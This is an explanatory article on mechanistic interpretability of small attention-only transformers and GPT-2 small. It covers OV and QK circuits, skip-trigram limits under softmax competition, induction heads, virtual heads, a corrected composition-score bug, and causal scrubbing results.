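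A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. In the one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, and the researchers also concluded from reading the tables that these heads copy. The calculation takes little compute because the products AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so moving W_O and W_U to the other end of the chain reduces a 50,000 by 50,000 matrix to a 64 by 64 one.

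But positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies every token. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, a and b, and this OV table:

| | Attending to a | Attending to b |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the logit of a | −1 | 3 |
| Effect on the logit of b | −2 | 4 |

The table's eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, so the head passes the test perfectly. Yet attending to a lowers the logit of a. The table copies two mixtures of the tokens, one with three parts a to two parts b and one with equal parts of both. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, here −1 + 4 = 3, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average.

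Elhage and colleagues discuss this weakness and consider other measures, such as the diagonal itself or how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. These also indicated that the heads copy. A harder problem is deciding what should count as copying. In somewhat larger models, some heads copy the gender, number or tense of nearby words rather than individual tokens, which helps the model choose a matching pronoun or verb form.

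### Why "keep … in" also predicts "bay"

The two tables can't represent every set of skip-trigrams. For a source a, a destination b and an output c, a head's contribution is a number that depends on a and b times a number that depends on a and c, so neither factor depends on both b and c.

English has the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", often with other words after "keep". Suppose a head gives "keep" 80% of its attention from "in" and 50% from "at", and its OV entries from "keep" are 3 for "mind" and 4 for "bay". The contributions are:

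| | "mind" | "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| After "keep … in" | 0.8·3 = 2.4 | 0.8·4 = 3.2 |
| After "keep … at" | 0.5·3 = 1.5 | 0.5·4 = 2.0 |

The head promotes the correct phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but also "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". After "in", it promotes "bay" more than "mind". Changing the attention can't reverse that order, because the OV entries from "keep" are the same whether the destination is "in" or "at".

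Elhage and colleagues call these errors bugs and often found them in their models. The rest of the model can reduce them. For example, the direct path could make "bay" less likely after every "in", or the model could use a separate head for each phrase, which would leave fewer heads for other work. The researchers did not measure how much harm the bugs do, but a later study of a one-layer language model scored individual weights for harm.

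Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025) derive the same factored form theoretically in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*. They study linear attention, which omits the softmax, and write its output as a sum over tokens. Each term is the strength of one token's effect on another, multiplied by a vector for the token exerting the effect. They prove that one layer can represent every function of this form exactly if the embeddings have at least as many dimensions as there are tokens. They propose a different module, HyperAttention, for dependencies among three or more tokens.

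### Softmax makes tokens compete

Elhage and colleagues describe a one-layer attention-only transformer as an ensemble of a bigram model and several skip-trigram models, with tables that can be read from the weights without running the model. In February 2023, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris objected that this isn't true as a mathematical statement. In a sum of skip-trigrams, each earlier token adds a fixed amount to the logits, whatever else the text contains. In a real head, the proportions of attention given to each token must add to one, so more attention to one token means less for the others. Elhage and colleagues mention in a footnote that the attention pattern depends on all the source tokens, but they don't pursue the point.

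Shlegeris's counterexample is a language with only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The task is to predict the last letter from the first three. Neither the first letter nor the second is any help alone, since each leaves T and F equally likely. Two attention heads can solve it when they attend from Q as follows:

| Token | Score in head 1 | Head 1 writes | Score in head 2 | Head 2 writes |
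|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100,000 | nothing | 100,000 | nothing |
| B | 100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | −100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | nothing |

On ACQ, head 1 puts all its attention on C and writes T. Head 2 puts all its attention on A and writes nothing, so the model predicts T. On BCQ, head 1 puts all its attention on B and writes nothing, while head 2 attends to C and writes F. The strings with D work the same way with T and F exchanged. Less extreme scores also work. With 5 and −5 in place of the large numbers, head 1 still gives C 98.7% of its attention on ACQ and only 0.7% on BCQ.

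No sum of skip-trigrams can do this. Let a, b, c and d be the total amounts by which the four letters push the prediction towards T and away from F, and let q be the push from Q itself. The four strings require

- q + a + c > 0 for ACQT,
- q + b + d > 0 for BDQT,
- q + a + d < 0 for ADQF,
- q + b + c < 0 for BCQF.

Adding the first two lines gives 2q + a + b + c + d > 0, and adding the last two gives 2q + a + b + c + d < 0, which is a contradiction. More heads wouldn't help, since they would only change the values of q, a, b, c and d.

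A and B determine which of the two heads is active, but they write nothing in either head. C promotes T in one head and F in the other with equal scores. Someone searching this model's tables for large effects on the output would probably conclude that A and B are irrelevant and that C's two contributions cancel.

Shlegeris gives a hypothetical example of how a language model might use the same trick. A head could suggest related nouns in news articles, which would be unhelpful in code. If it also attended strongly to Python keywords and wrote nothing when it did, it would be turned off in Python files. Its largest skip-trigrams would not show this. Shlegeris says nobody should rule out this possibility without evidence.

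Another participant in the discussion pointed out that competition also affects how repeated tokens add up. Suppose a head can attend either to the first token, in which case it writes nothing, or to copies of some token X. If X scores 10 and the first token scores 0, a single X gets more than 99.99% of the attention, and a second one changes almost nothing. If X scores 0 and the first token scores 5, one X gets 0.7% and two get 1.3% in total. The head detects whether X is present in the first case and roughly counts the copies of X in the second, although the OV table could be identical in both.

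### Olah's reply

Chris Olah, who developed the basic ideas of the framework, accepted the counterexample and described it as competition between skip-trigrams. Olah had known that they compete for attention, but hadn't realized that this could produce such behaviour. The word "independent" in the paper was meant to describe the separate heads, not the skip-trigrams within a head.

Olah compares the QK table to a table of binding affinities in molecular biology, which lists how readily proteins bind to one another. A protein with a high affinity can occupy a site and block one with a lower affinity. The table is still correct, but predicting what binds in a given mixture also requires knowing what else is in it. Likewise, a skip-trigram has a fixed score, but other tokens in the text can block it.

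Shlegeris is right that "ensemble" is too strong a word, and the proof shows this for any number of heads. Olah is also right that the tables contain no error. Together with the softmax formula and the position terms, they determine the model's output on every text, including the four strings above. But we can't infer from a single pair of entries what the model does when those three tokens occur.

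Shlegeris reports that participants in a research programme compared trained language models with sums of bigrams and skip-trigrams and found the fit reasonable but not excellent. They gave no figures.

### Competition in trained models

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on texts that contain two different names and then repeat one of them, as in "John Mary Mary". The model has to predict the name that occurs only once. A model with one head reached only about 50% accuracy. Its tables show that it attended to all tokens about equally and copied them, so both names received similar logits. A model with two heads in the same layer solved every case.

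Adhikari takes this as support for Shlegeris, arguing that skip-trigrams can't solve the puzzle, but that is true only of skip-trigrams that ignore position. Without position, and with all names treated alike, a name's logit rises or falls steadily with the number of times it occurs, so it can't be highest for exactly one occurrence. With position, skip-trigrams can solve the puzzle by adding 1 for a name in either of the first two places and subtracting 1 for a name in the third. For "John Mary Mary", John gets 1 and Mary gets 1 − 1 = 0. Skip-trigrams can't handle Shlegeris's four strings even when they take position into account.

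The trained model does seem to use competition, though. On average, its second head attends to the third name and to whichever of the first two names differs from it. In a one-layer model, a name's score can't depend on the other names, so the head can't directly look for a name that differs. Competition can still produce this pattern on average. If the third name scores high, it gets most of the attention. If it scores low, its earlier copy does too, and most of the attention goes to the other name.

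Competition is also central to the models in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). These 151 one-layer, one-head models were trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. In the OV table, nearly every number has its largest effect on its own logit, so the head copies the numbers it attends to. In the QK table, scores barely depend on the destination and rise by about 1.24 from each number to the next. The softmax turns that step into a factor of exp(1.24), or about 3.4. For the input 30, 30, 30, 31, the number 31 therefore gets about 3.4 times as much attention as each 30, which is 53% of the total.

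A list of this model's skip-trigrams shows only that every number predicts itself. The attention scores and the softmax explain how the model picks the largest number. A reader can understand the model well by reading both tables and remembering that the numbers compete for attention, which supports Olah's view of what the tables are for.

### Reading weights without data

The exchange also exposed a wider disagreement. Shlegeris counts a weight as understood only if one can tell its role without looking at the other weights or the data, and doubts that any method can explain a model without referring to its inputs. The four strings illustrate this doubt. If every string began with A, the best short description of head 1 would be a pair of skip-trigrams, "C … Q T" and "D … Q F", with no mention of competition, even though the weights would be the same.

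Olah agrees that data is useful, and compares it to watching a program run while trying to reverse-engineer it. Some judgements even require data. For example, the tables don't mark "keep in bay" as a mistake and "keep in mind" as correct, since the model implements both. But Olah's main concern is whether models will be safe on inputs unlike those in training, where a description fitted to familiar inputs may fail. In the protein analogy, a list of which proteins block each other in practice is shorter than a table of affinities, but only the table can predict what happens in a new mixture. One can also derive the list from the table once the mixture is known, but not the table from the list.

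Olah gives an example of the danger from early work at the AI company Anthropic. Researchers studied how language models do arithmetic, using only arithmetic expressions as inputs, and quickly found interesting patterns. Their explanation failed on the full range of training text, because the components involved were mostly doing other things.

Gross and colleagues used the tables to prove a minimum accuracy for their models over all 16.8 million possible inputs. Running the models on every input gives an average accuracy of 99.92%. A proof based on the separate tables guarantees at least 95.3% and needs about four million times fewer operations than running every input. Shorter proofs, which replace parts of the tables with simple summaries, guarantee about 70% at best, because they must assume that whatever the summaries leave out always does the most damage possible. These guarantees are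 still useful for a model with 64 tokens and one head, but a language model has far more left-out entries that would need this worst-case assumption.

The weights alone are much less informative in a larger model. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) studied which tokens each neuron or attention channel helps to predict in a 12-layer language model with MLP layers. The answer depended about equally on the component's weights and on when it was active. Its output weights alone narrowed the possibilities only to a seventh of the vocabulary.

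Looking at one head at a time is also risky because even accurate tables may show little about how the model solves its task. In *Transformers Are Uninterpretable with Myopic Methods*, Wen et al. (2023) studied transformers that process nested brackets. They proved that a layer's attention pattern can be almost random while the network as a whole still works, and found that ordinary training leads to very different solutions.

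Language models can now do some of this reading. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small character-level transformers, but withheld their embeddings and did not let it run them. In all 15 attempts, Claude's answer included the head that measurements had identified as copying. Asked what language the models had been trained on, it answered "English" all 15 times, although only some of them had been trained on English and the others had learned Python code and Japanese in Latin script. In the study that Kundu was replicating, GPT-6 Astra named the right language for three similar models in all six attempts. That study had few attempts and no controls for lucky guesses, but its result suggests the weights hold some information about the training data that Claude failed to find.

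## A two-layer attention-only transformer and the connections between its heads

In a one-layer model, the attention score between two tokens depends only on those tokens and their positions. The first layer of a two-layer model adds information about other tokens to the residual stream. Heads in the second layer read this information, so their scores can depend on longer patterns. Elhage and colleagues studied these connections in a model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. If its heads didn't interact, the second layer would only add more skip-trigrams.

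### Queries, keys and values

An attention head has one output matrix but three input matrices, for its queries, keys and values. A virtual weight W_I W_O can therefore connect head a in the first layer to head b in the second in three ways.

| Name | Virtual weight | What head a affects |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | W_Qᵇ W_Oᵃ | The query at the destination, and so where b attends from there |
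| K-composition | W_Kᵇ W_Oᵃ | The key at a source, and so how much attention that source gets |
| V-composition | W_Vᵇ W_Oᵃ | The information that b copies from a source |

Each head uses 64 numbers, so each of these virtual weights is a 64 by 64 matrix. Many of these matrices can be close to zero. The stream has 768 entries, and a head reads from and writes to only a small part of that space, so two heads can easily use separate directions.

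Path expansion shows what the first layer adds to the scores of the second. Write zᵢ for the embedding of the token at position i. After the first layer, the stream at that position is

xᵢ = zᵢ + Σₐ Σₖ Aᵃᵢₖ W_OVᵃ zₖ,

and head b scores position j from position i with

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_QKᵇ xⱼ.

With 12 heads in the first layer, each x is the sum of an embedding and 12 head outputs, so the score is a sum of 13·13 = 169 terms. One term compares the two embeddings, as in a one-layer model. Twelve terms involve a first-layer head on the key side only, another 12 on the query side only, and 144 on both sides.

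V-composition doesn't affect the attention scores, so researchers can study it with the attention pattern frozen. Freezing the pattern hides the effects of Q- and K-composition, because they change the pattern.

### The composition score

To find out which heads are connected, Elhage and colleagues reduced each pair of heads to three numbers. They used the Frobenius norm, written ‖M‖, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The scores are

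- Q-composition: ‖(W_QKᵇ)ᵀ W_OVᵃ‖ / (‖W_QKᵇ‖ ‖W_OVᵃ‖),
- K-composition: ‖W_QKᵇ W_OVᵃ‖ / (‖W_QKᵇ‖ ‖W_OVᵃ‖),
- V-composition: ‖W_OVᵇ W_OVᵃ‖ / (‖W_OVᵇ‖ ‖W_OVᵃ‖).

The score for queries has a transpose because the query multiplies W_QK from the left and the key multiplies it from the right.

Dividing by the separate norms removes the effect of large weights, so the score measures the overlap between what head a writes and what head b reads. For example, suppose the stream has two entries and W_OVᵃ has a 3 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so head a writes only to the first entry. If b's matrix has a 2 in the same corner and zeros elsewhere, the product has norm 6 and the score is 6/(2·3) = 1. If b reads only the second entry, the score is 0. If b's matrix is the identity, which reads both entries equally, the score is 3/(√2·3), or about 0.71.

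Unrelated heads also overlap a little by chance. The score for random matrices acting on a stream of 768 entries is about 1/√768, or 0.036. Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score they measured for random matrices of the same shapes. Most pairs of heads in their model scored much lower than random matrices.

The raw scores are small even for closely connected heads. If head a writes to exactly the 64 directions that head b reads, and both use all of them equally, the score is 1/√64 = 0.125. The score is near 1 only if both heads mostly use a single shared direction. It has no sign and doesn't measure how often either head is active on real text. It proved a poor guide to which heads communicate in larger models.

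### Induction heads

In the two-layer model, the scores were evidence of K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads. The first-layer head attends mostly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the one two places back. Elhage and colleagues call these second-layer heads induction heads. They continue sequences that have occurred before. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A occurs again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B.

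For example, suppose the tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the model has to continue a text that mentions "Mr. Dursley" and ends in "Mrs. Durs".

1. At the earlier "ley", the previous-token head attends to "urs" and writes information about it to the stream.
2. The induction head computes its key for "ley" from this information, so the key represents "urs".
3. At the end of the text, the induction head computes its query from the current token, which is also "urs".
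4. The query and the key match, so the head attends to "ley".
5. The head's OV circuit copies "ley" and raises its logit.

If the current token hasn't occurred before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and contributes almost nothing.

A single attention layer can't do this, because the score for "ley" would have to depend on the token before it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* by letting each head mix every token's key with the previous token's key, in a learned proportion. One-layer models with this change became much better at using earlier text to predict later tokens, which ordinary one-layer models barely learn to do. Deeper models with the change learned it earlier in training.

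### The term in the QK circuit

Elhage and colleagues write each of the 169 terms in a second-layer score as A_q ⊗ A_k ⊗ W. Here A_q describes how information moved between positions before reaching the query, A_k describes the same for the key, and W is a table that compares the resulting tokens. The symbol ⊗, a tensor product, keeps the three operations separate. The term behind an induction head is

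Id ⊗ A ⊗ W, with W = W_Eᵀ W_QKᵇ W_OVᵃ W_E,

where A is the previous-token head's attention pattern. The identity, Id, means that the query uses information from its own position. The term contributes

Σₖ Aⱼₖ tᵢᵀ W tₖ

to the score between destination i and source j. If A puts all its attention on the previous token, only k = j − 1 remains, and the contribution is the entry of W for the current token and the token before the source. For an induction head, that entry should be large when the two tokens are the same.

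Suppose the text is "a b c a" with a start token in front, and W is 5 for identical tokens and 0 otherwise. At the final "a", the source "b" gets a score of 5 because the token before it is also "a". The other four positions get 0, so the softmax gives "b" exp(5)/(exp(5) + 4), or 97% of the attention.

If the previous-token head is less precise, giving 70% of its attention to the previous token and 30% to the current one, "b" scores only 3.5, while each "a" scores 1.5 because it partly matches itself. The share of attention on "b" then falls to 75%.

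More complicated terms can match longer sequences. If the query reads from a first-layer head that attends one place back, and the key reads from another that attends two places back, the term compares the token before the current one with the token two places before the source. In the "Dursley" example, this checks that "D" came before "urs" both times.

An induction head's attention pattern shows that the head attended to "ley", but not that it did so because "urs" came before "ley". The previous-token head's pattern doesn't show how later heads use its output. Gradients can also miss the connection. When a position already has 97% of the attention, changing its score slightly has little effect, so a gradient-based method may assign little importance to the "urs" that made the match possible.

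### Checking the mechanism

Elhage and colleagues tested the induction heads on a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary and repeated three times. In a novel, a simpler head could seem to use induction by copying words that often fit, but in random text, knowing which tokens usually follow which doesn't help. The induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current one.

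Elhage and colleagues then checked this explanation against the weights. If it is correct, an induction head's OV table should copy tokens, and the table W in its QK term should match tokens with themselves. Both tables should then have mostly positive eigenvalues, which was also the test for copying heads in the one-layer model. When the researchers plotted all heads by these two measures, every induction head was in the extreme corner where both are positive.

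They considered whether this check was circular, because they had first noticed these heads by their large K-composition scores. But the scores measure only size. Replacing W with −W would leave the score unchanged but turn every positive eigenvalue negative, and the head would then avoid the tokens that an induction head attends to. The scores also did not measure whether the OV tables would copy. The check is therefore evidence for the mechanism, within the limits of the eigenvalue test.

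Olsson and colleagues later defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. In small attention-only models, scores for this behaviour correlated well with the eigenvalue measures.

### Virtual attention heads

V-composition joins two heads into something that works much like a single head. Multiplying out the path from a through b gives the attention pattern AᵇAᵃ and the matrix W_OVᵇ W_OVᵃ. Elhage and colleagues call this combination a virtual attention head. With the embedding and unembedding at its ends, it has an OV table like any other head:

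W_U W_OVᵇ W_OVᵃ W_E.

The product of the two heads' attention patterns describes moving information twice in a row. Suppose each head gives 90% of its attention to the previous token and 10% to the current one. Their virtual head then gives 81% to the token two places back, 18% to the previous token and 1% to the current one. These add to 100%, as they do for an ordinary head. A virtual head has no QK circuit of its own, so its pattern can change only if the pattern of one of the two heads changes.

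Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already do this. Combining a head that finds the start of a clause with one that finds a subject could similarly locate the subject of the previous clause. Virtual heads might also suit small tasks, such as passing on whether a text is in the past tense, where using the 64 numbers of an ordinary head would be wasteful. All of these uses are speculation about larger models.

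The number of virtual heads grows quickly with depth because any earlier head can combine with any later one. With 12 heads in each layer, the counts are:

| | 2 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary heads | 24 | 144 |
| Virtual heads made of two heads | 144 | 9,504 |
| Virtual heads made of three heads | 0 | 380,160 |

The number of pairs of heads grows with the square of the number of layers, and the number of triples with its cube. The total number of chains of all lengths grows exponentially. In a 12-layer model with 12 heads per layer, a path can pass through one of the 12 heads or skip the layer at each layer, so there are 13¹², or about 23 trillion, paths.

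Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, when they wanted to know which heads carry information between distant features of a language model. They avoided it by stopping each path at a new set of features in every layer, so no link passes through more than one head in a row.

Layer normalization scales paths by different factors depending on which layers they pass through. Elhage and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to compare the importance of virtual heads made from different layers.

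### Measuring whole groups of paths

Even if each virtual head is unimportant on its own, all 144 together could matter. Elhage and colleagues tested this with an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a model and measures how much worse its predictions become. They couldn't set the virtual heads to zero directly, because a running model never computes them separately. Running the expanded equations instead would have been extremely slow.

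The method runs the ordinary model several times and controls what the heads add to the residual stream. The order of a term is the number of heads its path passes through.

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with these patterns imposed. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the stream in its place. Only the direct path reaches the unembedding. Record the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text.
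3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run. The stream now contains the direct path and the individual heads. Record the loss.
4. Repeat step 3. Each repetition adds paths through one more head.

To see why this works, suppose the stream holds a single number, the embedding is 1, and the frozen model has one head per layer. The first-layer head multiplies what it reads by 2, and the second-layer head multiplies what it reads by 3.

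| Run with imposed patterns | Heads add to the stream | Final stream | Outputs saved for the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 and 0 | 1 | 2 and 3·1 = 3 |
| Second | 2 and 3 | 6 | 2 and 3·(1 + 2) = 9 |
| Third | 2 and 9 | 12 | not needed |

The direct path contributes 1, the two individual heads contribute 6 − 1 = 5, and the virtual head contributes 12 − 6 = 6, which is 3·2. The researchers compared the language model's losses from successive runs in the same way to find how much each group of paths improves the predictions.

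The virtual heads had only a small effect in this two-layer model, so Elhage and colleagues concentrated on the direct path and the individual heads, especially those in the second layer. They noted that virtual heads might matter more in larger models.

The ablation measures only V-composition, because every run uses attention patterns from the intact model. Those patterns already include what the previous-token head contributed to the induction heads' keys, so the result doesn't mean that the first layer is unimportant. Elhage and colleagues say that variants of the ablation could isolate the other two kinds of composition.

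### The error in the composition diagram

After publication, the researchers found a bug in a library they had written to speed up calculations with these matrices. The library sometimes moved a matrix from one end of a chain to the other, the same shortcut used to compute the eigenvalues of the OV tables quickly. The shortcut is valid for eigenvalues and the trace (the sum of the diagonal), but the library also used it for the Frobenius norm, which the move can change.

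For example, let A be a 2 by 2 matrix with a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere, and let B have its only 1 in the top left corner. Then AB is zero everywhere and has norm 0, but BA equals A and has norm 1. Both products have trace zero and all eigenvalues zero.

For K-composition, the researchers meant to compute

‖(W_Qᵇ)ᵀ W_Kᵇ W_Oᵃ W_Vᵃ‖,

but the library could move the first matrix to the end and compute

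‖W_Kᵇ W_Oᵃ W_Vᵃ (W_Qᵇ)ᵀ‖.

It made the same kind of mistake for Q- and V-composition. The faulty expression for K-composition contains two separate products. W_Kᵇ W_Oᵃ compares what b's keys read with what a writes, and W_Vᵃ (W_Qᵇ)ᵀ compares what a reads with what b's queries read. If either is zero, the whole expression is zero.

An induction head passes both comparisons because its keys read the previous-token head's output and its queries use the same kind of token information that the previous-token head moved. The faulty score was therefore high for induction and low for most other composition. A second-layer head could have a high true score and a faulty score near zero if its keys read the first head's output but its queries used some other kind of information.

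The error affected only the diagram of the scores, but the text relied on that diagram. The paper reported significant K-composition with just one first-layer head, and no significant Q- or V-composition. The corrected diagram shows more composition, mainly because two of the induction heads also depend on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. Chris Olah, who wrote the correction, notes that this agrees with the paper's remark that induction heads in other models often use more than one previous-token head.

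The strong connection between the previous-token head and the induction heads remained after the scores were corrected. The test on random tokens was unaffected because it didn't use the scores, and the eigenvalue check was unaffected because moving a matrix from one end of the chain to the other doesn't change the eigenvalues. The reply to the charge of circularity still holds, since the faulty score, like the correct one, is the same for W and −W. The finding that virtual heads matter little rests on the diagram and also on the ablation, which uses no norms. But the paper oversimplified the model by describing it as having one simple kind of composition, surrounded by heads that mostly work alone.

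### How much the simple mechanism explains

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested the account of induction heads in their own two-layer models. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis reports that they replaced the attention scores of individual heads with idealized ones. Removing the previous-token head changed the loss, and exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of that difference. For the induction head, a replacement that attended only to the first token and to tokens following an earlier occurrence of the current token recovered about 65%. Including matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%.

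*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* uses a stricter test. Causal scrubbing feeds unrelated text to the parts of a computation that an explanation treats as unimportant. If the explanation is right, the model should predict almost as well as before. The researchers used a model with eight heads per layer and looked only at predictions after tokens for which induction tends to help. Feeding the induction heads unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The researchers then measured how much of this 0.053 gap different explanations could recover.

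| What feeds the induction heads | Queries | Keys | Values | All three at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings for queries and values, the previous-token head for keys | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the other first-layer heads, with attention patterns from unrelated text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also three first-layer heads, treated as always attending to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
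| Also some unusual behaviour of the previous-token head, for example after quotation marks | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The simple account is least accurate for the queries. Several first-layer heads attend mainly to the current token or to earlier copies of it, which adds a predictable transformation of the token's embedding to the residual stream. The induction heads' queries depend on this transformed embedding as well as the original, so Q-composition is part of induction in this model.

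The 35% is compatible with Scherlis's higher figures because it comes from restricting the queries, keys and values all at once, while Scherlis replaced one attention pattern at a time. Both tests confirm that the previous-token head is important, and they show that a correct explanation of the main path can leave out much of what makes the heads accurate. Someone who looked only at the largest composition score would have found only the first row of the table.

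### Induction heads in larger models

MLP layers make it much harder to find induction heads from weights alone, so in larger models researchers usually identify them by their behaviour. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when the model also became much better at using earlier text. Some heads in the largest model could do more than copy. One that passed the random-token test also helped to translate between English, French and German by attending to the word that should come next.

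Induction heads can work in different ways. Olsson and colleagues found evidence that induction heads in GPT-2, which adds position information to the residual stream, can rely on Q-composition. In this mechanism, an earlier head attends to a previous copy of the current token and copies its position. The induction head's query shifts that position forward by one, so the head attends to the token after the previous copy. A search for K-composition with a previous-token head would miss these induction heads.

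Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use what comes earlier in its input, but their evidence for large models was only correlational. They measured in-context learning as the improvement in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared this measure with few-shot learning, working out a task from a few examples in the input. Across 12 models, few-shot learning depended mainly on different heads, called function vector heads, which encode the task. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the strongest function vector heads hurt few-shot learning about as little as removing random heads. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more in models with over 345 million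 parameters. Some function vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same division in three more models, although removing induction heads harmed few-shot learning more in two of them than in the standard one. Induction heads can be essential on artificial sequences of tokens. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all of them reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while a model with 3 billion stayed slightly above chance.

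Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, also found induction heads throughout Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. Those in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers can match tokens by sound or meaning. In a poem, for example, one head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because the words share a vowel, and then copies the line break as usual.

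K-composition is still part of the process in that model. Kamath and colleagues gave it a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". Earlier heads mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt, and later heads use this information in their keys to find "Sally". When the researchers suppressed this information in those keys, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

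## GPT-2 small: finding which attention heads communicate

The composition score identified a real connection in a two-layer model with 24 heads, but it works much less well in GPT-2 small. This language model, released by OpenAI in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that pairs of heads that earlier experiments had shown to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

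They cite *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) as evidence of the same noise in larger models. But that paper's model is even smaller than the earlier two-layer one, with 16 heads and a residual stream of 64 entries. In such a narrow stream, even random matrices score about 1/√64 = 0.125. Singh and colleagues could identify the strongest connections from the scores, but switching heads off gave much clearer results. In one test, they kept a single head in each layer, along with the second layer's original values, and measured how well each pair of heads solved a task with two labels, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. The best pair reached 90%.

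### A circuit with known connections

To test a score, researchers need heads whose roles they already understand. Merullo and colleagues used heads from a circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues had mapped in GPT-2 small in 2022. The circuit completes texts such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Researchers name heads by layer and number, counting both from zero, so 9.9 is the tenth head in the tenth layer.

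| Heads | What they do | What they affect |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, a duplicate token head | Attends from a repeated token to its earlier copy | The values of the inhibition heads |
| 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, the inhibition heads | Signal which name to avoid | The query of the mover head |
| 9.9, a mover head | Attends to a name and copies it | The output |
| 4.11, a previous-token head | Attends to the previous token | The keys of the induction head 5.5 |

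The table contains one example each of V-, Q- and K-composition. V- and Q-composition also dominate in a toy model with two layers and one head per layer, which Adhikari trained on a symbolic version of the task. Removing the first layer's contribution to the second layer's queries cut accuracy by about 100%, compared with 93% for the values and 27% for the keys.

### Splitting a head into 64 parts

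Merullo and colleagues suspected that two heads communicate through only a few of the directions available to them. To find these directions, they used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = Σᵢ sᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

For an OV matrix, part i measures how far the stream points along a unit vector vᵢ, multiplies the result by a strength sᵢ, and writes it along another unit vector uᵢ. The vectors vᵢ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the vectors uᵢ. Each part has rank one, so its output always lies on a single line. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 parts because everything it copies passes through 64 numbers. The researchers number the parts from zero, strongest first, so 8.6.2 is the third-strongest part of head 8.6.

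The composition score has a simple meaning for two such parts. If the earlier head's part is s u vᵀ and the later head's part is t p qᵀ, their product is

(t p qᵀ)(s u vᵀ) = t s (qᵀu) p vᵀ.

Its norm is t s |qᵀu|, and dividing by the separate norms t and s leaves |qᵀu|. This is the absolute cosine of the angle between the direction the first part writes and the direction the second part reads. It is 1 if the directions match and 0 if they are perpendicular. For random directions in GPT-2 small's stream, it is typically about 0.036, the same as for random matrices.

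The score for a whole head can hide a match like this because it averages over all the parts. Let M be the matrix with which the later head reads the stream: W_OV for values, or the transpose of W_QK for queries. Part i of the earlier head then has the score cᵢ = ‖M uᵢ‖ / ‖M‖. The directions vᵢ are perpendicular, so the squared norms of the parts add up, and the score c for the whole head satisfies

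c² = Σᵢ sᵢ² cᵢ² / Σᵢ sᵢ².

Suppose all 64 parts are equally strong, 63 of them score 0.036, and the matching part scores 0.3. The whole head then scores only 0.052, compared with 0.036 if no part stood out. If the matching part is half as strong as the others, the head's score falls to 0.041. Differences between heads that have nothing to do with communication could easily hide increases this small.

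Splitting the heads into parts also makes chance matches more likely. Two unrelated heads have 64·64 = 4,096 pairs of parts, and the largest cosine among that many random pairs would be about 0.14. A high score for one pair is therefore weak evidence until one compares it with the other pairs' scores or tests the pair's effect on the model.

### Channels for names to avoid

Merullo and colleagues mostly scored each part of one head against the other head's full matrix. In inhibition head 8.6, part 8.6.2 composed far more strongly with mover head 9.9 than the other 63 parts did, scoring 5 standard deviations above the average. The other inhibition heads also had one or two parts that stood out. Parts 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 of duplicate token head 3.0 composed strongly with the inhibition heads. On long sequences of random tokens, the activations along these two directions separated repeated tokens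 from new ones quite well.

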